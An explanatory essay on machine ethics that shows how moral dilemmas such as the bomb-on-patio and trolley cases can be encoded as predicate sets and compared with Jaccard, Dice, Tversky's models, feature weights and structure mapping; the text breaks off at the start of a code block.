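# Describing moral cases as sets of predicates and measuring how similar they are

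## What does it mean to describe a moral case as a set of predicates?

A moral case is a situation in which someone has to decide what to do, or in which other people judge what someone did. People usually tell such cases as stories, so before a program can compare two of them, someone has to put each into a form it can process. A common choice is a collection of short logical statements that are true of the situation, such as "Anna promised Ben a lift", "nine people are in danger" and "one person will die if the agent acts". A predicate is the form of such a statement, for example "x promised y", written `promised(x, y)`, and it is true or false of particular things. The set of predicates chosen to represent a situation is its encoding. A program can compare two encodings to measure how similar the situations are, and if people have already reached a verdict on one, it can apply that verdict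 to the other.

Most of this work belongs to machine ethics, which tries to build machines that can work out and choose the ethically best action. Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2020), in *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics*, divide the field into top-down systems, which apply an ethical theory their builders wrote in, and bottom-up systems, which learn. They match this division to an older one in philosophy, between reasoning from principles and reasoning from cases, and think a good system will need both. They argue for writing ethics in logic largely because people can read it. A person can inspect and correct a rule made of predicates, which is hard to do with a statistical classifier.

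### Why compare cases at all?

The motive for describing moral cases as sets of predicates is an old demand of justice, to treat like cases alike. A judge who excuses one debtor and punishes another must be able to name a difference between them. A program that works only from the predicates applies this demand more strictly than most people intend, because it gives the same verdict to any two cases with the same predicates, whatever else was true of them. Every difference that ought to change a verdict therefore has to appear in the predicates.

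Casuists compared moral cases methodically long before computers existed. They start from paradigm cases, on which nearly everyone agrees, and work outwards to harder ones by asking how each resembles a paradigm and how it differs. The practice was at its height between 1550 and 1650, when Jesuits used it in hearing confessions. Its reputation has never quite recovered from the attack by Blaise Pascal, who in the 1650s accused its practitioners of finding excuses for wealthy penitents. In 1988 Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin defended casuistry in *The Abuse of Casuistry*, arguing that the method is powerful and that the fault lay in its misuse. Pascal's complaint still applies to programs that compare cases, because someone who can freely choose which features of a case to mention can usually find a lenient paradigm that resembles it.

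Computer science has its own version, case-based reasoning, which grew out of work on memory at Yale University in the early 1980s. Aamodt and Plaza (1994), in *Case-Based Reasoning*, described it as a cycle: retrieve the most similar past case, reuse its solution, revise the solution if it fails, and retain the result for next time. Most applications still follow that cycle, according to *Overview of the 4R CBR Cycle Modifications* (2019). In ethics, the process roughly begins with someone encoding the new situation, called the target case. The program retrieves candidates from a case base, a stored collection of encoded cases with their verdicts. It compares each candidate with the target using a similarity function, which takes two encodings and returns a number. The best match becomes the precedent, and the program applies its verdict to the target. Revision is difficult in ethics. A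 mechanic who reuses a repair soon learns whether the engine starts, but a wrong moral verdict produces no comparable sign of failure, so a human judge has to check it.

In one of Aamodt and Plaza's examples, a new patient reminds a physician of another he saw two weeks before. He reuses the old diagnosis, assuming that the symptoms prompted the memory and not, say, the colour of the patient's hair. A program has no built-in way to tell which features matter, so somebody must record the symptoms and leave out hair colour, or at least give it little weight. Aamodt and Plaza therefore put deciding what to store in a case first among the problems of representation.

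### From a story to a list of statements

A predicate's arguments are the things that fill its slots. Gentner (1983), in *Structure-Mapping*, calls a predicate with one argument an attribute and a predicate with two or more a relation, so `large(x)` is an attribute and `collide(x, y)` is a relation. Some predicates, which Gentner calls higher-order predicates, take whole statements as arguments. For example, `cause(collide(x, y), strike(y, z))` means that the collision of x with y causes y to strike z.

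Suppose someone throws a bomb onto a patio and it kills a guest there. This might be described as `throws(agent, bomb)`, `stands_on(guest, patio)` and `cause(throws(agent, bomb), dies(guest))`, or as the single label `one_dies_if_act`, with no visible arguments. Gentner points out that for any relation among several things, one can define a one-place predicate that is true exactly when the relation holds, so this shortening is always logically possible. The short form is easy to store and count, but a program can't recover from it who threw what at whom, which matters a good deal when roles differ between cases. Attributes can also hide information. For example, `large(x)` really means large for its kind, so a large mouse is still smaller than a small star.

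In *An Integrated Reasoning Approach to Moral Decision-Making*, Dehghani, Tomai and colleagues (2008) converted a moral case from prose to predicates. In their example, a food convoy is on its way to a refugee camp during a famine. Sending it to a second camp instead would save 1,000 people there, but 100 people would die in the first. They started with a version in simplified English because the language software of the time could not handle unrestricted prose. The software identified the events (an order, a saving, the deaths), the two groups of people, the convoy and the "you" who must decide. It produced statements meaning that you give the order, that the convoy receives it, and that the order is to go to the other camp. Because the order was only a possibility, and one open to "you", the software inferred a choice between ordering and inaction.

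Dehghani and colleagues preferred this to encoding by hand partly because of what they call tailorability: a person who knows what the program ought to output may unintentionally pick the predicates that make the example work. Software with a general-purpose vocabulary reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. In *Moral Decision-Making by Analogy*, Blass and Forbus (2015) put eight dilemmas through the same language system and still had to amend the results by hand, for instance to state what a human reader would already understand, that when a trolley hits a bus, the passengers in the bus die.

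### Three running cases

Three small cases illustrate most of the difficulties. Waldmann and Dieterich (2007), in *Throwing a Bomb on a Person Versus Throwing a Person on a Bomb*, asked students at the University of Göttingen to imagine a restaurant in which a bomb threatens to kill nine guests. In one version, PATIO, somebody could throw the bomb onto the patio, where it would kill one guest. In the other, GUEST, somebody could throw one guest onto the bomb, which would kill that guest. In the third case, TROLLEY, the standard example from philosophy, a trolley with failed brakes is about to run over five workers, and a bystander can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one. Encodings of six predicates each might look like this.

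```
PATIO   = {restaurant, bomb, many_threatened, one_dies_if_act,
           many_saved_if_act, death_side_effect}

GUEST   = {restaurant, bomb, many_threatened, one_dies_if_act,
           many_saved_if_act, death_as_means}

TROLLEY = {railway, trolley, many_threatened, one_dies_if_act,
           many_saved_if_act, death_side_effect}
```

The encodings are illustrative, and one could defend others. In these, PATIO shares five predicates with GUEST and only four with TROLLEY, yet most people give PATIO the same verdict as TROLLEY.

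The evidence for those verdicts is fairly good. Waldmann and Dieterich had students rate from 1 (definitely not) to 6 (definitely yes) whether the person in the story should act, and analysed the answers of 56. The students generally recommended throwing the bomb and advised against throwing the guest. Three other pairs of dilemmas, about a train, a virus and a torpedo, showed the same reversal. Each student read only one version of each dilemma because, in pilot research, people who saw both versions noticed how similar they were and applied their verdict on one to the other, so the difference vanished. People therefore sometimes do what the programs do, which can be read as either a mistake or a correction.

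In these encodings, PATIO and GUEST differ only in the part that the death plays in the plan. The death in PATIO is a side effect of saving the nine, since the plan would have worked just as well if the patio had been empty. In GUEST, the plan needs the guest to land on the bomb, so the guest's death is the means of saving them. The doctrine of double effect, which goes back to Aquinas, gives this distinction moral weight. On one popular reading, a person with good intentions may cause a foreseen and unavoidable harm as a side effect, but may not intend a harm as a means to a good end. Blass and Forbus, who encoded both bomb cases, took this to be the difference between them.

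Waldmann and Dieterich concluded from a second experiment, with 123 students, that people respond to where the agent intervenes, on the threat or on the victim. In the experiment, a train was about to hit a bus with ten passengers. Some students read that a switch could send the train onto a parallel track, where it would hit a bus with two passengers. Their mean rating for acting was 4.85. Others read that the side track looped back to the main line, so that only the collision with the smaller bus would stop the train. This made the two passengers a means of saving the ten, but the mean rating was nearly the same, at 4.74. It fell to 3.73 when the plan was to push the smaller bus into the train's path. A study by Hauser, Young and Cushman had found intermediate judgments for a looping track, which Waldmann and Dieterich attributed to wording that likened the victim to a heavy object.

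If they are right, `death_as_means` is the wrong label for GUEST, and something like `act_moves_victim` should replace it. They also concede that the bomb cases differ in how close the agent is to the person who dies, so closeness would be another candidate. We can't choose between these labels using PATIO, GUEST and TROLLEY, because they all sort the three cases the same way. We would need a case like the looping track, where the labels give different results. Blass and Forbus acknowledge that later findings count against double effect, but keep it as the simplest and most comprehensive account of the verdicts they wanted to reproduce. That is a reasonable choice for a simulation, but the similarity function depends on it.

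### What the format has to settle

TROLLEY does not contain `bomb`, which could mean that there was no bomb or only that nobody recorded one. Reiter (1977) named these two readings in *On Closed World Data Bases*. Under the open world assumption, a program answers only what it can prove from its data, and a missing statement stays unknown. Under the closed world assumption, the program treats a statement as false if it cannot prove it. This requires the data to cover every case in which the statement is true, according to the textbook section *Complete Knowledge Assumption*.

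Treating unstated facts as false does no harm in the bomb and trolley cases. But if a story never mentions whether the agent tried to evacuate the restaurant, a closed-world program will assume the agent didn't try. Logic programs of the kind that Dyoub and colleagues survey let a rule fire when some statement "can be safely assumed to be false", so a rule that permits an act unless the death is a means would permit any act for which nobody had checked whether the death was a means. Blass and Forbus handle this by including the statements their program did not derive in the encoding, each inside a wrapper called `uninferredSentence`. The statement that the act uses a harm as a means is wrapped for PATIO but not for GUEST. Two cases can therefore match on statements that the program derived for neither.

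The running cases instead give the side effect its own predicate, `death_side_effect`. Without it, TROLLEY would share three predicates with PATIO and three with GUEST, so a plain count of shared predicates would no longer put TROLLEY closer to PATIO. The facts would be the same, since under a closed world the absence of `death_as_means` would already indicate that the death is a side effect.

A new case may also have a feature that no predicate in the vocabulary describes. Some programs ignore such a feature. PROTOS, an early system that Aamodt and Plaza describe, prompted the user to explain how the new feature was connected to those already in the system.

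Numbers raise a different problem. `many_threatened` is true of nine restaurant guests and equally true of the six soldiers in Waldmann and Dieterich's torpedo story, where saving the six costs three lives and not one. Exact figures would keep the difference, but then nine and ten are simply different symbols unless the similarity function can also do arithmetic. Blass and Forbus record only whether an option affects a significantly larger group. Dehghani and colleagues use an adjustable order-of-magnitude comparison, in which two quantities A and B count as close when

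|A − B| ≤ k · max(|A|, |B|)

and as distant when the gap is larger, with k between 0 and 1. Take nine deaths against one. The gap is 8. With k at 0.5 the limit is 4.5 and the outcomes are distant; with k at 0.9 the limit is 8.1 and they are close. The researchers raise k when a choice touches a sacred value, such as human life, because people then seem to pay less attention to the numbers. How much nine lives outweigh one therefore depends on a setting that somebody has to justify.

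The verdict on an act can depend on what would happen otherwise, so a description needs to cover more than the act and its consequences. For example, throwing a bomb onto an occupied patio is monstrous unless leaving the bomb alone would kill nine people. Both Dehghani and colleagues and Blass and Forbus encode inaction as a separate option. Blass and Forbus also mark the agent as directly responsible for the throw but not for the inaction, and they cite evidence that people prefer inaction when the consequences are equally bad. Some systems surveyed by Dyoub and colleagues use pairs of actions as the basic unit and learn a relation `supersedes(a1, a2)`, which holds when action a1 is preferable to a2.

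PATIO, GUEST and TROLLEY are less detailed. Two of their predicates describe what the act would bring about, and only `many_threatened` describes the alternative. A human reader infers that the nine will die if nobody acts, but the set does not contain that statement, and a program cannot use it without a rule for deriving it.

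## How is the similarity of two sets of predicates calculated?

The simplest similarity function counts the predicates that two encodings share. PATIO shares five predicates with GUEST and four with TROLLEY, so this function rates it as closer to GUEST. But a count favours long encodings. A precedent with sixty predicates has many more chances to match a new case than one with six, even if most of the sixty describe morally irrelevant details such as the weather or the furniture. Most measures therefore divide the count by something that grows with the size of the encodings.

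### Jaccard and Dice

Let A and B be two encodings. |A| is the number of predicates in A, A ∩ B is the set of predicates in both, and A ∪ B is the set of predicates in at least one. The Jaccard index, which the botanist Paul Jaccard devised in the early 1900s to compare the plants of different Alpine districts, divides the shared predicates by all of them:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

PATIO and GUEST contain seven different predicates between them, so their score is 5/7, or 0.71. PATIO and TROLLEY contain eight, so theirs is 4/8, or 0.50. The Dice coefficient, which Lee Dice and Thorvald Sørensen published independently in the 1940s, divides by the average size of the two encodings instead:

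D(A, B) = 2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

The Dice coefficient (D) gives 10/12 = 0.83 and 8/12 = 0.67. These values are higher than the Jaccard values (J), but the order is the same. Because D = 2J / (1 + J), D rises whenever J does, so choosing Dice over Jaccard never changes which precedent is nearest.

Two related measures work poorly for moral cases. The overlap coefficient divides the number of shared predicates by the size of the smaller encoding, so it equals 1 whenever one encoding contains the other. A precedent recorded only as `{many_threatened}` would score 1 against PATIO, GUEST and TROLLEY. The simple matching coefficient also counts the predicates that both cases lack, and divides by the size of the whole vocabulary. The running cases use nine predicates, and PATIO agrees with GUEST on seven of them and with TROLLEY on five. If somebody adds 91 predicates about shipwrecks and hospitals,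 none of them true of these cases, agreement rises to 98 and 96 per cent, although the cases have not changed. This measure also relies on the closed world assumption.

### Tversky's ratio and contrast models

Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, brought Jaccard, Dice and several other measures under one formula. Most psychologists at the time represented objects as points in a space and dissimilarity as the distance between them. Tversky thought this suited colours and tones better than faces, countries or personalities, and he represented objects as sets of features. In his ratio model, the similarity of a to b is

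S(a, b) = f(A ∩ B) / [f(A ∩ B) + α·f(A − B) + β·f(B − A)]

Here A − B is the set of predicates that only a has, B − A is the set that only b has, and f gives the weight of a set of predicates. For now, f can be the number of predicates in the set. The nonnegative parameters α and β determine how much A − B and B − A reduce the score.

With α = β = 1, the denominator is the number of predicates that at least one case has, and the formula is Jaccard's. With α = β = ½, the denominator is the number of shared predicates plus half the number that only one case has. This equals the average size of the two encodings, so the formula is Dice's. With α = 1 and β = 0, the denominator is f(A), and the score is the fraction of a's predicates that b also has.

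Tversky's other formula, the contrast model, subtracts where the ratio model divides:

S(a, b) = θ·f(A ∩ B) − α·f(A − B) − β·f(B − A)

He derived it from assumptions about how people order pairs of objects by similarity, such as the assumption that adding a common feature or removing a distinctive one makes two objects more alike. With all three parameters at 1, PATIO and GUEST score 5 − 1 − 1 = 3, while PATIO and TROLLEY score 4 − 2 − 2 = 0.

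| Measure | PATIO–GUEST | PATIO–TROLLEY | GUEST–TROLLEY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared predicates | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Jaccard | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Dice | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Contrast model, θ = α = β = 1 | 3 | 0 | −3 |

The measures agree on the order because all three cases have six predicates, so each extra match removes one unmatched predicate from each case. The two models can disagree when encodings differ in length. Suppose two brief cases share three predicates and have one unshared predicate between them, while two detailed cases share twelve and have eight unshared. The brief pair has the higher Jaccard score (0.75 against 0.60), but the detailed pair has the higher contrast score (4 against 2).

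People can judge one pair of things to be both more similar and more different than another pair. Tversky asked one group of 30 students which of two pairs of countries was more similar, and another group of 30 which was more different. The students knew a lot about West and East Germany, and 67% of the first group chose them as more similar than Ceylon and Nepal, while 70% of the second group chose them as more different. Tversky suggested that people attend more to common features when they judge similarity and more to distinctive features when they judge difference. In a moral case base, this would matter to someone who wants to distinguish a precedent, which means arguing that it differs from the target case in a way that stops it from applying, because the precedent with the most in common with the target may also differ from it the most.

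Tversky presented his axioms as a description of how people judge similarity, and contrasted them in this respect with the axioms of rational choice. A score from either model may therefore predict which cases people will find alike, but it doesn't establish whether those cases deserve the same verdict.

### When direction matters

In both models, a is as similar to b as b is to a if α = β or if the two encodings have the same total f. The cases in the running example meet the second condition, so their similarity is symmetric for any α and β, but most real case bases will not meet this condition.

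People often judge A to be more similar to B than B is to A. Tversky asked 69 students to choose between two phrases, and 66 preferred "North Korea is similar to Red China" to the reverse. Across 21 pairs of countries, students also gave higher ratings when judging the similarity of the less prominent country to the more prominent one than the other way around. Tversky proposes that people focus on the subject of the comparison, so its distinctive features count for more (α > β).

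In programs that use precedents, there is a better reason for asymmetry than imitating this habit. If a is the target case and b the precedent, α is the penalty for anything new in the target and β is the penalty for anything missing from it. A precedent usually comes with details that played no part in the verdict, so their absence from the target should reduce the similarity only slightly. But a new fact in the target might overturn the verdict. Hahn and Chater (1998), in *Understanding Similarity*, give the example of an heir who murdered the person he was to inherit from. The ordinary rules of inheritance all applied to him, but he was not allowed to inherit, on the principle that nobody should profit from their own wrong.

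Suppose an ordinary inheritance is described by six predicates, and the murderer's case has the same six plus `heir_killed_owner`. With α = 0, the cases match perfectly. Some programs effectively do this, including the legal reasoning system GREBE. Hahn and Chater point out that its matching ignores features of the new case that the precedent lacks. With α = 1, the score is 6/7, or 0.86, still a very close match. Asymmetry therefore helps only a little here unless the murder predicate also has a large weight, and someone would have to foresee the murder to assign that weight.

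Setting β to zero is risky too. If the precedent allowed an act because the death was a side effect, then the absence of `death_side_effect` from the target matters a great deal. With β at zero, a target with the single predicate `many_threatened` would also score 1 against every precedent that contains it. When the aim is to carry verdicts from precedents to targets, setting α above β and keeping both above zero seems a sensible default, though the best values depend on how much irrelevant detail the precedents contain. When the aim is to model people's judgements, Hahn and Chater thought a symmetric measure might be close enough. They note that the asymmetries in experiments had been fairly small, and that nobody had yet measured them with legal materials.

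### From scores to a verdict

A nearest-neighbour program gives the target case the verdict of the precedent with the highest similarity score. Suppose the target is PATIO and the case base holds GUEST, with the verdict "don't act", and TROLLEY, with the verdict "act". PATIO's unweighted Jaccard score is 0.71 with GUEST and 0.50 with TROLLEY, so the program returns the verdict "don't act", although most people would throw the bomb onto the patio. The other measures in the table would also pick GUEST.

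A program can decide a case by taking a vote among the verdicts of several precedents. A third precedent, TRUCK, might describe a bystander who can steer a runaway truck away from a crowd and into one pedestrian. It has the same verdict as TROLLEY, but a street and a truck instead of a railway and a trolley. TRUCK also scores 0.50 against PATIO, so "act" wins by two votes to one among the three nearest precedents, or by 1.00 to 0.71 if votes are weighted by similarity. If the program also stores a restaurant case in which someone could push a waiter onto the bomb, that case scores 0.71, and the vote among the three nearest precedents becomes two to one against acting. The result therefore depends on how many restaurant cases happen to be stored.

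Skillicorn, Billingsley and colleagues say in *Case-Based Similarity for Social Robots* that such methods are sensitive to both the number of neighbours and the similarity measure. They also describe a method related to proportional voting, Gilboa and Schmeidler's case-based decision theory, which values an option by the outcomes of past choices and weights each outcome by how similar its case is to the present one.

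A threshold is a minimum similarity score. If no precedent reaches it, the program gives no verdict and a person has to decide. This can stop the program from applying a remote precedent, but the same threshold can admit different precedents under different measures. At a threshold of 0.6, Jaccard admits only GUEST as a precedent for PATIO, while Dice admits both GUEST and TROLLEY. A vote among the admitted precedents can therefore give different results under Jaccard and Dice, even though both rank the precedents identically.

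Thresholds can also fail when a program stores its own verdicts as new precedents. Suppose the threshold is 0.4 on the Jaccard index and the case base holds only GUEST. TROLLEY scores 0.33 against GUEST, so if TROLLEY came first, the program would refer it to a person. But if PATIO comes first, the program gives it GUEST's verdict and stores it. TROLLEY then scores 0.50 against PATIO, and the program advises against diverting the trolley. Tversky illustrates the same pattern with an example from William James, in which Jamaica is like Cuba and Cuba is like Russia, but Jamaica is not like Russia. Casuists also work from case to case, but at each step they can check whether the resemblance is the one that justified the verdict.

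Searching the whole case base also takes time, which grows in proportion to the number of precedents. To reduce it, a program can sort cases into clusters beforehand and search only the closest cluster, as Skillicorn and colleagues mention. Counting shared predicates takes so little computation that search time hardly matters for a few thousand short encodings. It matters much more when a program has to match roles and relations, and Blass and Forbus call exhaustive matching of that kind computationally intractable.

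### What the weights decide

An obvious way to fix PATIO is to remove the surface features. Without `restaurant`, `bomb`, `railway` and `trolley`, PATIO and GUEST share three predicates out of five, for a Jaccard score of 0.60, while PATIO and TROLLEY share all four, for a score of 1. The program now gets PATIO right, but it can't distinguish PATIO from TROLLEY, so it could never give them different verdicts, even if somebody later argued that bombs and trolleys differ in some way that matters.

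Weights are a more gradual way to do this. Instead of counting predicates, f adds up their weights, and deleting a predicate amounts to giving it a weight of zero. Keep all the predicates of the running cases and leave each at weight 1, except the two about how the death comes about. Give both `death_side_effect` and `death_as_means` the weight w. PATIO and GUEST still share five predicates of weight 1, but they differ in both of the heavy ones. PATIO and TROLLEY share one heavy predicate and three light ones, and differ in four light ones. Their weighted Jaccard scores are

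J(PATIO, GUEST) = 5 / (5 + 2w)

J(PATIO, TROLLEY) = (3 + w) / (7 + w)

Setting these equal and multiplying out gives w² + 3w − 10 = 0, whose only positive solution is w = 2, where both scores are 5/9, or 0.56. The nearest precedent is GUEST when w is below 2 and TROLLEY when it is above 2, so the advice on whether to throw the bomb changes at that value. At w = 3, for example, GUEST scores 0.45 and TROLLEY scores 0.60. There is no mathematical reason to choose 3 over 1. Someone who sets w at 3 has made a moral judgement that it matters a lot whether a death is a means or a side effect.

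The break-even point also depends on how many details of the setting the encoder includes. If each case has n setting predicates, PATIO shares a weight of 3 + n with GUEST and 3 + w with TROLLEY. All three encodings have the same total weight, so the scores are equal when w = n. With two setting predicates per case, w has to exceed 2 for PATIO to score as more similar to TROLLEY. If the encoder adds the tables, the waiters, the hour and the music to PATIO and GUEST, and four details of the railway to TROLLEY, w has to exceed 6. A weight that gives the right answer for one set of encodings can therefore give the wrong one after morally irrelevant details are added.

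Extra weight can also bring the program's advice into line with popular opinion on one case and push it out of line on another. LOOP encodes the looping-track case of Waldmann and Dieterich, in which the collision is the means of stopping the train. It is TROLLEY with `death_as_means` in place of `death_side_effect`. Without extra weight, LOOP scores 0.71 against TROLLEY and 0.50 against GUEST, and the program advises acting, as the students did on average. At w = 3, which brings PATIO into line with popular opinion, LOOP scores 0.45 against TROLLEY and 0.60 against GUEST, and the program advises against acting. If the designer instead puts the weight on whether the act moves the threat or the victim, the program agrees with the students on both cases. Philosophers who accept double effect could still say that the students were wrong about LOOP.

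One way to choose weights is to ask people. Tversky had 48 students rate the similarity of all 66 pairs of 12 vehicles, and had 40 others list each vehicle's features. A score based on counts of common and distinctive features correlated with the ratings at 0.72. The correlation rose to 0.87 when he gave more weight to features that more students had mentioned, and to 0.94 when he derived the weights from the similarity ratings themselves. So weights can improve predictions considerably, at least for vehicles. But Tversky warned that people may mention a feature often because it is easy to name or recall, even if it has little effect on similarity. For example, anyone who retells the restaurant story will mention the bomb, so weighting by frequency of mention would give it a high weight whether or not it affects similarity much.

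Weights may also depend on which other cases are being considered. Tversky asked two groups of 35 students which of three countries was most like Austria. When the options were Sweden, Hungary and Poland, 49% chose Sweden and 36% Hungary. When Norway replaced Poland, 14% chose Sweden and 60% Hungary. He explained that people sort the options into groups and give more weight to the features that define those groups. Political alignment stands out when Poland and Hungary are both options, and geography presumably does when Norway and Sweden are. The average shift across 20 such sets was much smaller, at 9 percentage points, but statistically reliable. A Jaccard score with fixed weights cannot reproduce this effect because it depends only on the two cases being compared.

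In the running cases, a program can't find the right weights just from how the predicates divide the cases. `restaurant` and `bomb` are true of PATIO and GUEST and false of TROLLEY, while `death_side_effect` is true of PATIO and TROLLEY and false of GUEST. Each is true of two of the three cases, so a rule based only on that division must give these three predicates the same weight. Only the moral verdicts on the cases distinguish them, which is why some programs learn from judged cases. If the rule also gave no weight to the three predicates that all the cases share, since they don't divide the cases, the scores would be 2/4 for PATIO and GUEST and 1/5 for PATIO and TROLLEY, making GUEST, the wrong precedent, look even better by comparison.

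### When the importance of a feature depends on other features

So far each predicate has had one weight, whatever else is true of the case. Skillicorn and colleagues argue that this cannot work in general. For a robot, for example, the weather may be critical outdoors but is mostly irrelevant indoors. Before a program can compute the similarity of two situations, it has to use some of their attributes to work out which others matter. They conclude that similarity between cases cannot simply be a metric, meaning one fixed rule for calculating the distance between lists of attribute values.

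Such dependence is common in moral and legal cases. Hahn and Chater mention a man who has paid by cheque, which is normally some evidence that he meant to keep his contract, but very little if the chequebook was stolen. Adding a weight for the cheque to a weight for the theft misses this, because the theft changes how strong the evidence from the cheque is. Waldmann and Dieterich suggest something similar for the bomb cases. They think people focus on whoever the intervention acts upon and give less weight to victims in the background, a tendency they call intervention myopia. When someone throws a guest onto the bomb, people focus on the guest and think less about the nine people who would otherwise die. If that is right, `many_saved_if_act` has a smaller weight in GUEST than in PATIO, though it is true of both.

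A designer can add predicates for combinations, such as `cheque_from_stolen_book`, and give each its own weight. This works if someone knows which combinations matter. The nine predicates of the running cases form 36 pairs, and a hundred predicates would form 4,950, not counting combinations of three or more.

The alternative is to compare each pair of cases only on the attributes that matter to that pair. Skillicorn and colleagues object that the resulting scores are hard to compare. If a program compares A with B on one set of attributes and B with C on another, it isn't clear what it means for one score to be higher. Two matches out of three and eight out of twelve both give 0.67, but the second score rests on four times as many attributes. Suppose also that a program compares settings only when both cases happen in the same kind of place. PATIO then scores 0.71 against GUEST on all the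 predicates and 1.00 against TROLLEY on the four that remain. TROLLEY scores higher only because the program no longer counts its differences from PATIO, so the result isn't the success it appears to be.

Their own system for social robots divides attributes into three types: affordances, which are things one can do in a place; contexts, which are places in a broad sense; and properties, such as temperature. It treats verbs, nouns and adjectives as signs of the three types, and estimates how closely words of each type are related from how often they occur together in paragraphs of the Simple English Wikipedia. An overheard request to buy iced coffee from a coffee chain becomes a case with the affordance "buy", the context "coffeechain" and the property "iced". The system then adds related words with smaller weights, so that the case can also match situations not described in the same words.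 It stores each case as two tables of numbers, one linking affordances to contexts and one linking contexts to properties. To compare two cases, it subtracts one case's tables from the other's. For each table, it takes the square root of the sum of the squared differences, and then it adds the two results.

This last step uses a fixed measure of distance between lists of numbers, so any sensitivity to context has to come from the earlier step, in which the system adds related words. It isn't obvious how adding words would make the weather count for less indoors. The design makes cases easier to build and generalise, but it seems to leave the original objection largely unanswered.

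The evidence is also thin. Skillicorn and colleagues show tables of related words and one worked case, built from "sing", "dylan" and "musical". Some results are sensible, such as "bob" and "singer" as neighbours of "dylan". Others reflect accidents of the text. For example, the verbs linked to "dylan" include "massacre", which they trace to one of the gunmen in the Columbine school shooting. They report no moral cases and no test of whether the similarity scores lead a robot to better decisions. Their property tree also joins "bad" with "good" and "false" with "true", because words that describe the same dimension tend to appear in the same places. They discuss this problem for "hot" and "cold". It would be serious in ethics, since a measure based on word use might well place "permitted" close to "forbidden".

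### What similarity can settle

Hahn and Chater compared the psychology of similarity with legal reasoning and case-based programs, and found that none of the formal accounts, including the spatial models and Tversky's, explains how features are selected. They take seriously Nelson Goodman's objection that any two things share endlessly many properties, and reply that similarity is a relation between representations. Similarity can be calculated exactly once someone has chosen a representation, but much of what explains the result is how they chose it.

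In law, the choice of predicates can be the whole dispute. In *Donoghue v Stevenson*, a woman fell ill after drinking ginger beer from an opaque bottle that contained a decomposing snail. A later case about a worm in a bottle doesn't match the predicate `snail_in_bottle`, but it does match `animal_in_bottle`, and a case about some other contaminated product might match only `foreign_body_in_product`. Choosing among these predicates means deciding how far the precedent extends, and therefore what the law is. Hahn and Chater add that a designer who knows exactly which features to record already has a good theory of the subject, and so needs precedents less. Precedents are most useful where the theory is poor, which is also where it is hardest to know which features to record.

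They therefore separate finding relevant precedents, which is based on similarity, from deciding the case, which also involves purposes, consequences and views about what the law should become. The final judgment of which cases are alike will rarely match the one that started the search.

Hahn and Chater use this distinction to answer Kevin Ashley and Edwina Rissland, who argued in 1988 that legal programs should avoid numerical weights. Ashley and Rissland observed that lawyers do not reason with such weights, that a factor's importance changes with the situation, and that committing to weights early can prevent useful arguments. Hahn and Chater agree that fixing the final weights amounts to making the decision, so a program should not do it in advance. But they think the search still needs some kind of weights, because different parts of an old case become relevant as the new case changes.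 People may use weights without being able to report them. Hahn and Chater think the dependence on context rules out fixed weights but not flexible ones, though they admit that nobody had a good account of where flexible weights would come from.

They also adopt the working assumption that people judge all similarity by one process, using different knowledge each time, but they allow that comparing shapes and comparing legal cases may be different activities. If so, a formula's success with vehicles or countries is weak evidence that it will work for moral cases.

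They advised using case-based programs in law only for retrieval, in areas with many factually similar cases. Their example is a system for building regulations that finds the relevant precedents and leaves the decision to the user. For PATIO, such a program could show GUEST and TROLLEY, along with the predicates on which each differs from PATIO. The user would then have to decide which difference matters.

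## What if it matters who does what to whom?

Gus threatens Hana, and Hana kills him. Carl threatens Dana and then kills her. The first killing is self-defence and the second is murder. Each case can be encoded as two statements:

```
SELF_DEFENCE = {threatens(Gus, Hana), kills(Hana, Gus)}

MURDER       = {threatens(Carl, Dana), kills(Carl, Dana)}
```

The similarity functions described so far ignore each predicate's arguments. A program that uses these functions reduces Carl's and Hana's cases to `{threatens, kills}`, gives them a Jaccard score of 1, and applies Carl's verdict to Hana. Keeping the arguments causes the opposite problem. If Eve threatens Finn and kills him, her murder and Carl's score 0 because they have no statements in common. `kills(Eve, Finn)`, for example, is a different statement from `kills(Carl, Dana)`.

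A program therefore has to work out who in one case corresponds to whom in the other before it compares any statements. If it pairs Carl with Eve and Dana with Finn, the two murders become identical. When it compares self-defence with murder, it can pair Carl with Gus, who also makes a threat, so that the threats match, or with Hana, who also kills, so that the killings match. Either way, only one of the two statements in each case matches, which makes three different statements altogether, so the best Jaccard score is 1/3.

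The two pairings lead to different conclusions but have the same number of matching statements, so counting matches can't determine which to use. If the murder case also contains `guilty(Carl)`, for example, the program infers that whoever is paired with Carl, Gus or Hana, is guilty.

The number of possible pairings also grows quickly as the lists get longer. Two lists of seven items can be paired in 5,040 ways, and two lists of nine in 362,880 (Turney, 2008, *The Latent Relation Mapping Engine*). A program that compares detailed cases needs a way to find a good pairing without trying them all.

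### How structure mapping pairs two cases

According to Gentner's structure-mapping theory, people who draw an analogy match the relations in two situations and give much less weight to attributes. The standard example compares the solar system with an atom. Planets revolve around the sun as electrons were once thought to revolve around the nucleus, so the sun corresponds to the nucleus and the planets to the electrons, even though the sun is enormous and the nucleus is tiny.

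The Structure-Mapping Engine (SME), which Falkenhainer, Forbus and Gentner published in 1989, turns the theory into a procedure. It begins with local matches, which are pairs of statements, one from each case, that have the same predicate. Each local match implies that the statements' arguments correspond. The two threats imply that Gus corresponds to Carl, and the two killings imply that Hana corresponds to Carl.

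SME then combines local matches into larger mappings. Within a mapping, each item can have at most one partner, and two statements can match only if their arguments match too. Carl can't be the partner of both Gus and Hana, so the threats and the killings end up in separate mappings.

SME chooses between mappings by scoring them. *A Cognitive Model of Recognition-Based Moral Decision Making* (Dehghani, 2009) explains that each match gets an initial score, and that a match between relations adds part of its score to the matches between their arguments. Suppose every match starts at 1 and the part added is half. Three unconnected matches total 3. If one of them is a `cause` statement whose arguments are the other two, those two rise to 1.5 each and the total is 4. SME therefore scores a shared chain of causes higher than the same number of unconnected matches, a preference that Gentner calls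 systematicity.

Large cases produce large scores, so Blass and Forbus normalise each score by dividing it by the one the target case gets when SME matches it with itself. This works roughly like Tversky's ratio model with α = 1 and β = 0, since it measures how much of the target the precedent covers, regardless of what else the precedent contains.

Finally, SME finds statements in the precedent that have no counterpart in the target but are connected to statements that do. It copies them into the target, replacing each person or thing with its partner. These copies are called candidate inferences, and they may be false. They can include verdicts. For example, if a solved case includes the statement that diverting the trolley is the right choice, SME can propose that throwing the bomb is the right choice in the target.

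The running cases show what matching roles can achieve. Here is each of them again with arguments and without the details of the setting.

```
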